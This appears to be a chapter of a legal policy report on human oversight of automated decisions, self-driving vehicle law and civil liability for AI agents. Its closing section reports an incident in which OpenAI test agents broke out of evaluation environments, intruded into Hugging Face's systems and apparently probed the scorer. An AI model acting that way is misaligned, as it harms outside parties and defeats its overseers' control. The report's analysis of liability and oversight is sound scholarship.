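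In the agency example, a minister who announced that software would stop 2,780 people's benefits, most of them wrongly, would face an outcry. If she says instead that a trained caseworker confirms every case, the plan sounds prudent, though nearly the same people lose their money. The vendor can say that its product only advises, and the agency can say that it relied on the product. Four years later, the same assurance is still common in the United States. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) finds it in the White House's AI policy framework and in new state legislation.

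Green's argument is persuasive for rules that require only a human presence, but less so for Article 22 as the courts now interpret it. Marta can argue that the decision was unlawful because the caseworkers' review wasn't meaningful, which she couldn't do if the law had no oversight rule. It is also unclear whether agencies would give up the software if nobody had to oversee it.

Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, objects to such rules because she considers the evidence for automation in fields such as health care, transport and public administration strong enough that the law should sometimes keep humans out of the loop. Her argument has little force for software that is wrong in 71 per cent of its flags. It is stronger for decisions to grant the benefit. If the software could reliably identify people who qualify, paying them at once would help them, and a caseworker's approval would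 mostly add delay.

### The moral crumple zone

When Marta's story reaches the newspapers, the agency may discipline the caseworker who clicked "confirm". *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

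One of her examples is the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In 1979 they took steps that uncovered the reactor core, and part of it melted. But as Crootof and colleagues recount, one instrument showed a valve as closed when it was open, and none showed whether water still covered the core. Boeing likewise first blamed the pilots after two 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators then found a flaw in the automated flight-control system. Boeing had also misled the American aviation regulator about the system, so the pilots' training materials contained too little information about it.

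An oversight rule can create a crumple zone by design, because it requires a named person with formal authority at the point where the harm occurs. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* warns against such scapegoating and argues that the failures are often outside the human's control. It distinguishes setups in which a person only monitors the software, acts once at the end, or interacts with it throughout, and argues that the law should assign responsibility accordingly. The caseworkers act once at the end, with almost no information, so most of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the screen and set the workload. But a caseworker who had an hour and the wage records, and still confirmed without looking, would deserve some of the blame.

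### Evidence before use

Green proposes moving the burden from the individual overseer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show empirically that the proposed oversight works. It would then have to submit that justification for democratic public review and approval. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, likewise speak of "encircling" benefits software with human oversight, which suggests much broader oversight than one reviewer at the end.

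The agency could run such a test cheaply by taking 200 flagged files that investigators had already resolved, 142 of them on innocent people, and mixing them into the caseworkers' ordinary work. Suppose the caseworkers clear 6 of the 142 when they have nine minutes per file and see only the score, but 120 when they have 45 minutes and the wage records. The agency would know that the first arrangement is nearly worthless and that the second requires about 15 caseworkers instead of 3. It could then hire more caseworkers, flag fewer people or abandon the software.

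Reviewers in such a trial may take more care than usual if they suspect a test, and their attention may fade after a year of routine, so the agency would have to keep adding resolved files to the queue unannounced. No experiment can settle how many innocent people it is acceptable for the process to miss, so somebody must decide that. An agency that wants the software also has reason to choose easy files, so an outside body should select them.

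The AI Act does not explicitly require such a trial. But Article 14 says that people must be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively", and a regulator could reasonably refuse to accept a claim of effective oversight without trial results. The technical standards that will add detail to the Act could also require them. The start date is now in December 2027, so the agency has a year to find out whether its caseworkers would have caught the mistake in Marta's file.

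## Control of a vehicle without a human driver

States have never agreed on a general treaty duty of human control over weapons, but they have agreed on one for road vehicles. The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), signed in Vienna, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. Since July 2022, the treaty has allowed an automated driving system to take the driver's place. It leaves each country to decide who is then responsible for how the vehicle behaves.

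### The driver's duty of control

Article 8 of the Vienna Convention contains the two basic rules: a moving vehicle "shall have a driver", and the driver must "at all times" be able to control it. Article 1 defines a driver as a person. Under Article 13, drivers must keep the vehicle under control so that they can exercise due care and perform every manoeuvre required of them, and they must choose a speed that lets them stop within the distance they can see.

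A court can measure whether a driver met the requirement to be able to stop within the distance they could see. If the driver could see 40 metres ahead but needed 60 to stop, the car was not under control, however attentive the driver felt. The texts on autonomous weapons contain no requirement this precise.

The United Nations' record of the *Convention on Road Traffic* lists 91 parties, not including the United States or China. In 2016, the parties loosened the driver's duty to control the vehicle for the first time, but still required a driver. Since then, a driver-assistance system has counted as compatible with that duty if it meets UN technical rules or if the driver can override it or switch it off.

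### Article 34 bis and "dynamic control"

Article 34 bis goes further. Under the text in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS* (2021), the requirement to have a driver is "deemed to be satisfied" while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with

- domestic technical regulations and any applicable international instrument on vehicles; and
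- domestic legislation on how such vehicles operate.

The amendment defines an automated driving system as hardware and software that exercise *dynamic control* of a vehicle on a sustained basis. Dynamic control means carrying out all the real-time operational and tactical functions needed to move the vehicle, including steering, changing speed, watching the road, responding to events, and planning and signalling manoeuvres. Deciding where to go, or whether to travel, is not a real-time function, so a passenger who picks the destination does not exercise dynamic control.

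The commander in the radar case likewise left the real-time functions to her munitions. But those functions include selecting what to destroy, so she gave up much more control than a passenger, whose choice of destination seldom affects who gets hurt.

Article 34 bis treats only the requirement to have a driver as satisfied, and does not say who takes over the driver's duty of care. It applies only in the territory whose rules the system meets, so a car that lawfully drives itself in one country may need a human driver after crossing the border.

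The amendment procedure made the change easier than it would have been in the weapons talks, because a single objection could not block it and governments that did nothing counted as accepting it. The UN circulated the text in January 2021, and it would have failed only if more than a third of the parties had rejected it within a year.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, governments meeting in Geneva approved the first worldwide technical rules for self-driving vehicles. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that they voted twice on identical rules because two separate agreements govern vehicle standards. Under the 1958 agreement, which has 62 parties, once one country approves a vehicle, manufacturers can sell it in the others without further checks. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, China and Canada, has no such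 mutual recognition, and each country must write the rules into its own law before they become binding.

The version under the 1958 agreement, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July. It will take effect after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object.

The regulation requires an automated system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This is a stricter standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. A manufacturer has to prove it with a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by simulations, track tests and real driving. Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* lists further requirements:

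- Auditors must examine how the manufacturer manages safety throughout the vehicle's life.
- The vehicle must record safety data, and the manufacturer must report collisions and other critical events promptly.
- Someone must be able to shut the driving system down remotely.
- The software is not supposed to change its driving behaviour by learning on the road.

The rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after sale than on pass/fail criteria, as Japan's representative explained according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. This approach suits software that has to handle countless traffic situations, but it depends heavily on the reviewer's ability to find flaws in a manufacturer's argument. In countries that approve vehicles before sale, the reviewer is a public authority. Under the 1998 agreement,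 it may be a designated assessor, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) notes.

### Who answers for the driving in Britain

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* divides the driver's duties among three parties. This scheme applies only after the government has authorised the vehicle as able to drive itself safely and legally without a human monitoring it.

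| Role | Main duties | Consequences of failure |
|---|---|---|
| *User-in-charge*: a person in the vehicle who could take control but is not driving | Stay fit to drive, and take over when the vehicle asks | Ordinary driving offences apply again once the time for taking over has run out |
| *Authorised self-driving entity*: usually the manufacturer or software developer | Keep the vehicle safe and lawful, and give the regulator safety information | Fines, or loss of the authorisation |
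| *Operator* of journeys with no user-in-charge, such as driverless taxi rides | Detect problems during the journey and respond to them | Fines, or loss of the licence |

While the vehicle is driving itself, the user-in-charge commits no offence "arising from the way in which a vehicle is driven". If the vehicle runs a red light, the regulator takes action against the company. The user remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance.

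A request to take over must leave the user enough time to get ready, and the vehicle must be able to cope if nobody responds. These conditions address the problem that the Delft simulator drivers faced when the software failed without warning. Under them, the company must build a workable handover and cannot assume that a person can always step in.

The company is not criminally liable for each manoeuvre as a driver would be, so a death may lead to a fine or a withdrawn authorisation without anyone being guilty of a driving offence. However, the Act makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information or give false safety information, with a heavier penalty if someone dies as a result. A similar offence for weapons could apply to the procurement officer in the radar case.

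Most of this division of duties is not yet in effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* reports that the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered driving software since 1 January 2026. Most of the rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May. But the user-in-charge's immunity is not yet in force, and the government plans to complete the scheme in late 2027.

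Rules on marketing will start sooner, on 7 January 2027. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*, they appear intended to distinguish clearly between vehicles that drive themselves and systems that assist a driver. Two fatal crashes in the United States involved people who had stopped watching the road when they were still legally required to watch it.

### Tempe: a prosecution of the safety driver

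On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the safety driver, employed to watch the road and intervene. Her phone was streaming a television programme. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, she looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

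The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and relied on the safety driver instead. It had also reduced the crew in each car from two people to one.

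The board named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of safety drivers and lack of measures against the complacency that automation encourages.

In March 2019, prosecutors announced that they had found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash. Because of the plea and the settlement, no court decided how much Uber was to blame.

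Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. She could have seen Herzberg and braked, and it was reasonable to ask her not to watch a television programme. But Uber designed a job that required watching a mostly reliable machine for hours, then removed the second operator and disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking. Prosecuting her alone could not address those decisions.

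### Benavides v. Tesla: a divided verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, had been standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

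Autopilot steered the car and controlled its speed, but Tesla required the driver to stay attentive. McGee had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control, and Tesla argued that he alone was at fault. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for the crash and McGee, who had settled with the plaintiffs separately, 67 per cent responsible. The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million. Tesla's share was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant's conduct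 instead of compensating for a loss.

Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to set the verdict aside. She refused in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, and the appeal was still pending in August.

On 9 July, several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) page summarises the objection that the verdict would force manufacturers to adopt safety features that are not industry standard. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punitive damages have no legal basis when the driver was mainly to blame. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive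 award to three times the compensation (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Three times Tesla's share of the compensation would be about $128 million.

The Foundation's argument is weak as a general principle, because a manufacturer's conduct can be serious enough to punish even when the driver is mostly to blame for the crash. The appeals court may still disagree with the jury about whether Tesla's conduct was that serious.

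The two cases ended differently partly because one was criminal and the other civil. A criminal court must convict or acquit each defendant, and prosecutors had not charged Uber. A civil jury can divide responsibility by percentage, so the jury could still consider Tesla's design despite McGee's obvious carelessness.

The British immunity would not have protected Vasquez or McGee, because both had to watch the road and so neither would have been a user-in-charge. The new rules are clearest for vehicles that need no supervision. They do much less for cars that still need supervision but drive well enough that people stop paying attention.

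### What could work for weapons

Several of these tools could work for weapons. A law could require the manufacturer to keep a munition up to an approved standard, the commander to use it only in the conditions it was approved for, and the operator to respond to warnings. The UN weapons draft of December 2025 already contains a counterpart to the ban on learning in use.

An automated car that cannot handle a situation can pull over and stop. Some weapons have a similar safe fallback, but others do not. A loitering munition that cannot tell a weather radar from a military one can hold its fire and neutralise itself, though this means missing a target. If a ship's missile defence holds its fire, the incoming missile may hit the crew.

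Road safety also benefits because passengers, manufacturers and pedestrians all want the car not to hit anyone. In war, the enemy wants the weapon to fail and may disguise targets or imitate their signals. Remote shutdown is a sensible safeguard in a taxi, but in a weapon it gives the enemy a link to jam or take over.

This also affects how much test results can show. Suppose careful drivers cause one death per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death before a regulator could be 95 per cent confident that its death rate was no higher. The 8,000 or so robotaxis in China and the United States at the end of 2025 could together cover that distance in nine months if each drove 50,000 miles a year, though they run several companies' software. The munitions seem far easier to test. If there were no errors among 149 randomly chosen civilian vehicles,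 a tester could be equally confident that the error rate was below 2 per cent, although an enemy can make such a test unrepresentative.

Military secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. Vehicle manufacturers will have to report serious incidents to the authorities, and insurers have a financial reason to investigate crashes. But a government at war can classify the logs of a mistaken strike, and ordinary insurance usually excludes war damage. A military may also approve its own weapons, as the Pentagon does, with no outside body able to withdraw the approval.

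Article 34 bis could leave so much to domestic law because a country that approves unsafe cars mainly endangers people on its own roads. Those people can complain to its regulator, sue in its courts and vote against its government. The crew of the weather truck could do none of this in the commander's country. If a weapons treaty also left the required level of control to domestic law, each state would decide how much risk to impose on other countries' civilians.

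The human driver was also easier to replace because the Vienna Convention required control to keep driving safe, and a machine may one day drive more safely than a person. A lower error rate would not meet Amoroso and Tamburrini's demand that a moral agent make decisions about life and death. A treaty that justified human control by accuracy alone could lose that requirement in the same way once tests showed that machines were more accurate, so drafters who share their view would need to write the moral reason into the text.

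## Civil liability and the law of agency for AI agents

Someone hurt by an automated car can look for the company that holds the car's authorisation. Most AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as booking travel, buying goods or testing computer networks, have no such authorisation scheme, so the people they harm depend on general private law. That law sometimes makes one person pay for what another person did, but lawyers disagree about whether it can also make someone pay for what a program did.

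### Answering for someone else's acts

In law, an *agent* is a person who acts for another, the *principal*. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) takes its definition from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, under which both parties agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and subject to her control. The relationship is *fiduciary*, meaning that the agent must be loyal to the principal's interests. Control here means the right to give instructions, whether or not the principal uses it, so a shop owner who spends the summer abroad is still her manager's principal.

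She can become liable for what he does in several ways:

- *Actual authority:* the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that she wants him to act. If she tells him to restock coffee, she has to pay for the coffee he orders.
- *Apparent authority:* the other party reasonably believes that the agent has authority, because of something the principal said or did. If she privately forbids orders above $1,000 but presents him to suppliers as her manager, she will probably have to pay for an order of $1,500.
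- *Vicarious liability:* an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however careful the employer was.

Vicarious liability has limits. Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, gives the example of a nightclub, which is liable if its bouncer works the door too roughly and breaks a customer's arm, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. A principal is also not usually vicariously liable for the acts of an independent contractor. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that courts distinguish contractors from employees by looking at the contract and at how much control the principal exercised.

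### Where software does not fit

An AI agent cannot agree to act for anyone. It owes no duty of loyalty or care, and it has no money to pay a judgment. The Restatement therefore classifies computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions, even in a way nobody expected, its user faces the same legal consequences as if any other tool had malfunctioned.

Treating software as a tool works well when the software makes statements or sales. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him because it had not taken reasonable care to keep its website accurate.

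The tool theory helps victims less with accidents and intrusions. An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee committed a wrong, and software that owes no duties cannot commit one, so the victim has to prove that a human or a company was at fault. A firm that replaces an employee with a program could therefore reduce its liability even if the program is no safer.

Actual authority is also hard to apply. Kolt imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. A human assistant would understand that the instruction does not permit selling counterfeits. The doctrine depends on what the agent reasonably believed, and a court cannot question a program about its beliefs.

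### Objective standards

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law should judge what an AI program does by objective standards instead of looking for a state of mind in it. They would hold the people and companies behind the program responsible. Private law already uses similar standards in places. Courts interpret a contract by what a reasonable reader would take it to mean, and they judge a driver by what a reasonable driver would have done. Ayres and Balkin also argue that nobody should owe less care because they used a program instead of a person.

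On this approach, a court would ask whether selling counterfeits was a reasonable way to carry out the user's instruction, and it plainly was not. The standard is harder to set where programs and people have different abilities. An agent that reads 10,000 contracts in an hour may catch a hundred clauses that a lawyer would miss but overlook one that any lawyer would notice. An objective standard also leaves open which of the parties behind the agent should pay, since one company may have trained the model, another may have given it access to a bank account, and a customer may have set the task.

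### When less control means less liability

Kolt points out that if liability depends on how much control an operator exercises, the operator can escape liability by exercising less control.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an operator's purchasing agent has a 4 per cent chance each year of making an error that costs an outsider $1 million. Human monitoring would cost $15,000 and reduce the chance to 1 per cent. The monitoring is worth having because it prevents an expected $30,000 of harm.

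| Liability rule | Operator's expected cost without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Liable only if it exercised control | $0 | $25,000 |
| Liable only if it was careless (negligence) | $40,000 | $15,000 |
| Liable regardless of care (strict liability) | $40,000 | $25,000 |

If liability depends on the control an operator actually exercised, the operator does best by not monitoring the AI agent. Under either of the other rules, it has an incentive to pay for monitoring. Extending command responsibility to autonomous weapons would create a similar incentive for armies.

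Existing doctrine already deals with part of this. The absent shop owner is still liable because she kept the right to control her manager. Gabison and Xian add that principals can be liable for their own carelessness in selecting or supervising an agent. They suggest that *negligent selection* would cover the choice of an AI agent, and *negligent supervision* would cover what happens when that agent hands subtasks to other AI agents. But a company can also give up the right to control, for example by selling an agent that lets the customer control every setting, under a contract stating that the customer alone directs it.

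Kolt would allocate liability according to who was able to prevent the harm. An operator that could have monitored its agent would not escape liability by choosing not to. This approach resembles the economic theory of the *least-cost avoider*, under which the person who could have avoided an accident most cheaply should pay for it. Gabison and Xian point out that users are often poorly placed to find defects in an AI agent and may be unable to correct the ones they find. That favours putting liability on the provider. However, the provider cannot foresee every use, and a customer who connects an agent to a hospital's payment system may be the only person who knows what could go wrong there.

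A company's ability to prevent harm is therefore a better basis for liability than the control it exercised. But a court would need evidence of what each company could see and change at the time, and the companies hold most of the records.

### Agency law as a design guide

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, think it is a mistake to impose rules made for humans on software. They use agency law to identify which harms to avoid, and look to engineering for ways to avoid them. Penalties and incentives work on human agents, but a program can be built without the ability to take a given action.

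Much of that power depends on application programming interfaces (APIs), the defined channels through which one program asks another to do something. For example, a pizza chain can set its API to refuse an agent's order for a thousand pizzas, a fear raised in the literature, or to ask for confirmation first. Desai and Riedl also rely on *value alignment*, the training that makes a model refuse harmful tasks. They find that it leaves out loyalty to the user and the avoidance of conflicts of interest, which agency law has long required, and they want developers to train for both. They also want agents to explain what they are doing, so that users can stop a mistake as well as reverse it.

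This is useful advice for engineers, and preventing harm is better than suing over it. Kolt is more doubtful about monitoring and enforcement, because AI agents act very quickly and nobody can fully interpret their decisions. The two positions are compatible for ordinary shopping, where an API can enforce a limit without anyone understanding the agent. APIs offer much less protection against an agent that gets around the channels meant to contain it. A design guide also does not determine who pays when a design fails, so it cannot replace a liability rule.

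### Contracts made by software

In 2024 the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. Legislatures can enact it with or without changes, and it has legal force only in states that do so.

Between the parties to a contract, Article 7 attributes an automated system's actions to whichever party their agreed procedure specifies. If they have not agreed on a procedure, it attributes the actions to the person who used the system for that purpose. Attribution does not require the program's consent or the user's knowledge of the particular sale.

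Under Article 8, the other party may not rely on the system's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Suppose a shop's agent sells a $900 laptop for $450, a kind of error that Desai and Riedl also discuss. A buyer could reasonably think the laptop was on sale, so the shop would probably have to deliver it. If the price were $9, the buyer should realise that something was wrong.

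The result is close to apparent authority, since both depend on what the other party could reasonably believe. But the model law covers only contracts, so it provides no remedy for a stranger whose computer the agent damages.

### Fault, danger and defects

A third party harmed by an AI agent can sue for negligence, but it is hard to show what reasonable care means in such a case. Weil notes that even developers cannot verify whether a model is aligned, and that the defendant usually holds the evidence.

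Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm even if they took care to avoid it. US courts already apply this rule to blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals, because these activities remain dangerous even when done carefully. Weil argues that developing the most advanced AI belongs in the same category. He supports bills in Rhode Island and New York that would make the developer liable when an AI system does something that would be a civil wrong if a human did it, provided that no user or intermediary intended it or was careless.

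The main objection is the size of the risk. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, warn that strict liability will discourage the use of AI agents if companies have no practical way to manage or insure it. Weil accepts that some harms would exceed what a developer could pay, at which point liability stops deterring. He proposes compulsory insurance, with punitive damages scaled to the risks that insurers will not cover. Such damages could work when an agent causes a small accident that might have been a large one, but a jury would have to quantify a disaster that never happened.

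Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. In the United States, it has been unclear whether software counts as a product or a service. Gabison and Xian think that agents become more like services as they become more autonomous, which would bring them under negligence and possibly vicarious liability. Greater autonomy might therefore make it harder for a victim to use product liability.

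### The EU's new product rules

The European Union's Directive 2024/2853, on liability for defective products, defines software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

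Under the older directive of 1985, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. That defence does not suit an AI agent that the developer keeps changing. The new directive therefore keeps a manufacturer liable while the product is within the *manufacturer's control*, for defects that arise from its software, its updates or its failure to provide an update needed for safety. A manufacturer still has control after a sale if it supplies or authorises updates or modifications, or if it is able to supply updates. It therefore cannot end its liability by neglecting a product it could still repair, which avoids much of the problem Kolt describes.

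A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after its release. Blycha and colleagues also cite this ability when they argue that a deployer cannot use an agent's unpredictability as an excuse.

The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but several presumptions make this easier. Suppose Ana buys an AI agent in 2027 to organise her files, and it deletes her family photographs after an update.

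1. If she can make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
2. The court also presumes a defect if she shows an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or a breach of mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage.
3. If the agent was defective and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
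4. If the logs are so complex that proof is still excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. It also has a defence if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control, although member states may restrict this defence. Developers of learning systems will probably rely on it often, so the directive is less strict than its reputation suggests.

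The directive also protects only individuals, so a company cannot claim. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, except data used for professional purposes. Ana can therefore claim for her photographs.

For other losses, victims depend on national law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove through disclosure of evidence and a presumption that the fault caused the AI system's output. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

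### Should an AI agent be a legal person?

Another solution would be to make the agent itself a defendant. Companies show that a legal person need not be human. Lawrence Solum examined the idea for artificial intelligence in 1992, and in 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons". In 2020, it concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

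The case for giving AI agents legal personality is partly practical. If every agent had to hold money or insurance, a victim could claim against the agent without first working out whether the developer, the deployer or the user was to blame. Personality would also allow an AI agent to be a party to an agency relationship, since a legal person can owe duties. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib go further and defend rights for future AI systems on economic grounds.

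The case against giving AI agents legal personality is that a company could use an agent as a shield. It might give each agent $100, let it take large risks, and leave victims able to recover no more than $100. Limited companies pose the same danger, but people run them, and courts can sometimes hold those people liable. The law can require the developer or deployer to buy insurance without making the agent a legal person. Blycha and colleagues propose registering each agent as a legal *object* tied to an identified person or company, which would make it easier to find a defendant without making the agent one.

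Weil describes a narrower change that would strengthen victims' claims. If the law treated AI systems as owing the ordinary duties of care, the company could be vicariously liable for their misconduct on an assigned task, even though the systems had no money. But if a model pursued an unintended goal it had acquired in training, it would resemble the bouncer who left his post, and the company would probably not be liable in a case where many people would most want it to be.

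### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were in internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. Weil reports that they reached limited internal datasets and some credentials, and that the cleanup may be costly.

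OpenAI controlled almost everything a principal could control. It trained the models, set their tasks, decided to reduce the safeguards, and built and monitored the test environment. Hugging Face controlled only its own servers, and nobody is known to have told the agents to attack it. OpenAI also influenced the later inquiry. As Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains, the company asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July.

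| Route to compensation | What Hugging Face would have to prove | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | An agent committed a civil wrong in the course of its work | Poor, because software owes no duties |
| Negligence | OpenAI was careless, and this caused the losses | Reasonable, and better since August |
| Strict liability | The harm came from an abnormally dangerous activity | Uncertain, because courts would have to extend the category |
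| EU product liability | A defective product on the EU market harmed an individual | None, because the victim is a company and the main model was unreleased |

Even if agents could owe duties, the parties could still dispute the scope of the agents' work. Weil thinks OpenAI would be liable because the agents used unlawful means to pursue the end it had set for them, a high score. OpenAI describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". METR judged in its August report that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Whether they were after a high score or an understanding of the scorer, their aim still concerned the test, so they resemble the rough bouncer more than the jealous one. OpenAI could reply that cheating defeats the purpose of a test.

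The evidence on negligence has changed since July, when Weil thought that OpenAI's precautions were "not obviously careless". The company disclosed more in August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. A claimant could therefore point to a known risk and an available precaution. OpenAI could answer that testing dangerous capabilities requires fewer restrictions on the model, but this is a weaker reason for not monitoring it.

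Hugging Face might still struggle to recover its costs, because American courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses caused by negligence. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on 31 July that it would not take legal action "at this time", according to AFP's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026). The law professor Ryan Calo told AFP that a criminal case was unlikely to succeed, since it would require at least recklessness, and that later defendants would find it harder to call such an incident unforeseeable.

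### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Others have sued instead. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, filed a complaint in a California court under the state's anti-hacking and unfair competition laws. It seeks an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computers without permission, but no damages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). LASST claims a right to sue because it had to divert staff and money to respond to the incident. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

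California's AB 316 prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. This removes the defence that Air Canada tried, but it does not by itself make a company liable, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability. LASST also has to show the state of mind that the anti-hacking law requires. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST alleges the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems, and that employees or officers caused this with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness". A court may well reject the claim about the agents' knowledge, for the same reasons that agency law is a poor fit. The claim about the employees or officers could succeed if the warning signs reached people who chose to ignore them.

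California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, after fifteen state attorneys general had demanded answers from the company. His complaint alleges unfair competition and a *public nuisance*, which is conduct that harms or endangers a community. The complaint concerns OpenAI's own decisions about testing, so it does not depend on treating the AI agents as anyone's agents in law. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

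California's complaint states that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks and that no court has ruled on the allegations. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, though a court might count violations differently.

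The other remedies California seeks matter more. It wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants a court order requiring secure test environments and monitoring. To write such an order, a judge would have to decide how closely people must watch agents during testing and when someone must be able to stop them.
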